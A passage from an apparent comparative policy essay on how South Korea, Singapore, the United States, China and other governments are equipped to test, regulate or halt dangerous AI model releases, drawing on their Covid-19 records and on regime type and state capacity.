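South Korea contained the coronavirus in 2020 by giving authority to a respected specialist. It now has a law that covers both the development and sale of large AI models, and strong domestic developers to apply it to. The law's fines are small, but this is a problem only if companies defy the ministry, which is less common in South Korea than in the United States.

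Singapore can't stop an AI release in San Francisco or Hangzhou, but it can organise a defense better than almost any other country. One government runs the whole territory, infrastructure operators already report incidents within two hours, and the public tends to believe officials. This may be the most relevant kind of preparation for a country exposed to mistakes made elsewhere. But Singapore's pandemic record is an imperfect guide, since a small island with good border controls had advantages against a virus that it will not have against software.

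### China and the United States

State capacity predicts how well a government carries out its leaders' decisions. The two main host countries are both capable by world standards, so on capacity alone both should be able to enforce an order against a handful of domestic companies, and neither should have much of an advantage. Regime type instead predicts who finds out about a failure, who can object, and how easily leaders can ignore the failure and the objections.

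The prediction from regime type has partly come true in the United States. Elections and a free press have not made the federal executive open about its testing, but they have made its secrecy harder to hide. OpenAI published its failures, journalists reported the troubles at the testing center, members of Congress asked questions, and a state government sued when the federal government did not. The public knows that a secret framework exists and complains that it is secret. Yet former officials would speak to the Associated Press only anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions.

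Capacity explains the American weaknesses less well. The United States can use export controls against a single AI model and employs the NSA's specialists, so it could fund a testing center properly. Its leaders chose to spend only $10 million a year on one, much as the country's laboratories went underused in early 2020. A change of mind would be enough to fix the problem.

The best case for the American government is that it has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies, their executives and much of their computing power, so a president could probably stop a release within a day. Voluntary cooperation also has advantages, because a company may show a partner things it would hide from a prosecutor, and officials who write rules too early can focus attention on the wrong danger. California and New York can act if the federal government doesn't. This case depends on the president recognising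 the emergency in time and on companies telling the truth before then.

For China, regime type predicts both speed and concealment. Rules that took effect in November 2025 give network operators hours to report a serious cyber incident, a much shorter deadline than California or New York sets for developers. But the reports go to the authorities, and a short deadline does not change what happens to officials who report bad news to their superiors. China's disease-reporting network failed in Wuhan because officials silenced the doctors.

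China's record on AI incidents is hard to interpret. If Chinese companies announce few incidents with AI agents, there are at least three possible reasons: their agents may behave better, their agents may be less capable and so cause less trouble, or the companies may be keeping quiet. China's reported Covid-19 deaths in 2020 raised the same uncertainty but turned out to fit the evidence on excess deaths, so it would be a mistake to always assume concealment. AI incidents have no equivalent of excess deaths, though, so outsiders may have no second source to check.

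There is also a serious case for China's government. Of the two hosts, only China requires an assessment before a model reaches the public, and its regulators use their powers. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said that a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products. Officials can order a company to stop without first persuading a judge, and the top leader has said that he takes the risks seriously. This system would be more likely than the American one to catch a dangerous model before launch, provided that the assessment tested for the danger.

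The main objections concern what that system doesn't cover. Companies can use models internally without the assessment. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Once people have downloaded the weights, even a very powerful state can't take them back. And officials who worry more about politically embarrassing answers than biologically dangerous ones will spend more of the testing time on political content.

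Across the six governments, regime type does not predict how strict AI rules are. Among the democracies, the EU and South Korea have binding laws, while Britain and the American federal government rely on voluntary agreement. Of the two governments without fully competitive elections, China requires assessments and Singapore uses voluntary frameworks. General state capacity doesn't predict strictness either, since all six governments are capable but have made quite different choices. Six cases can't establish much, but they fit the view that what leaders want explains more about AI rules so far than regime type or state capacity does.
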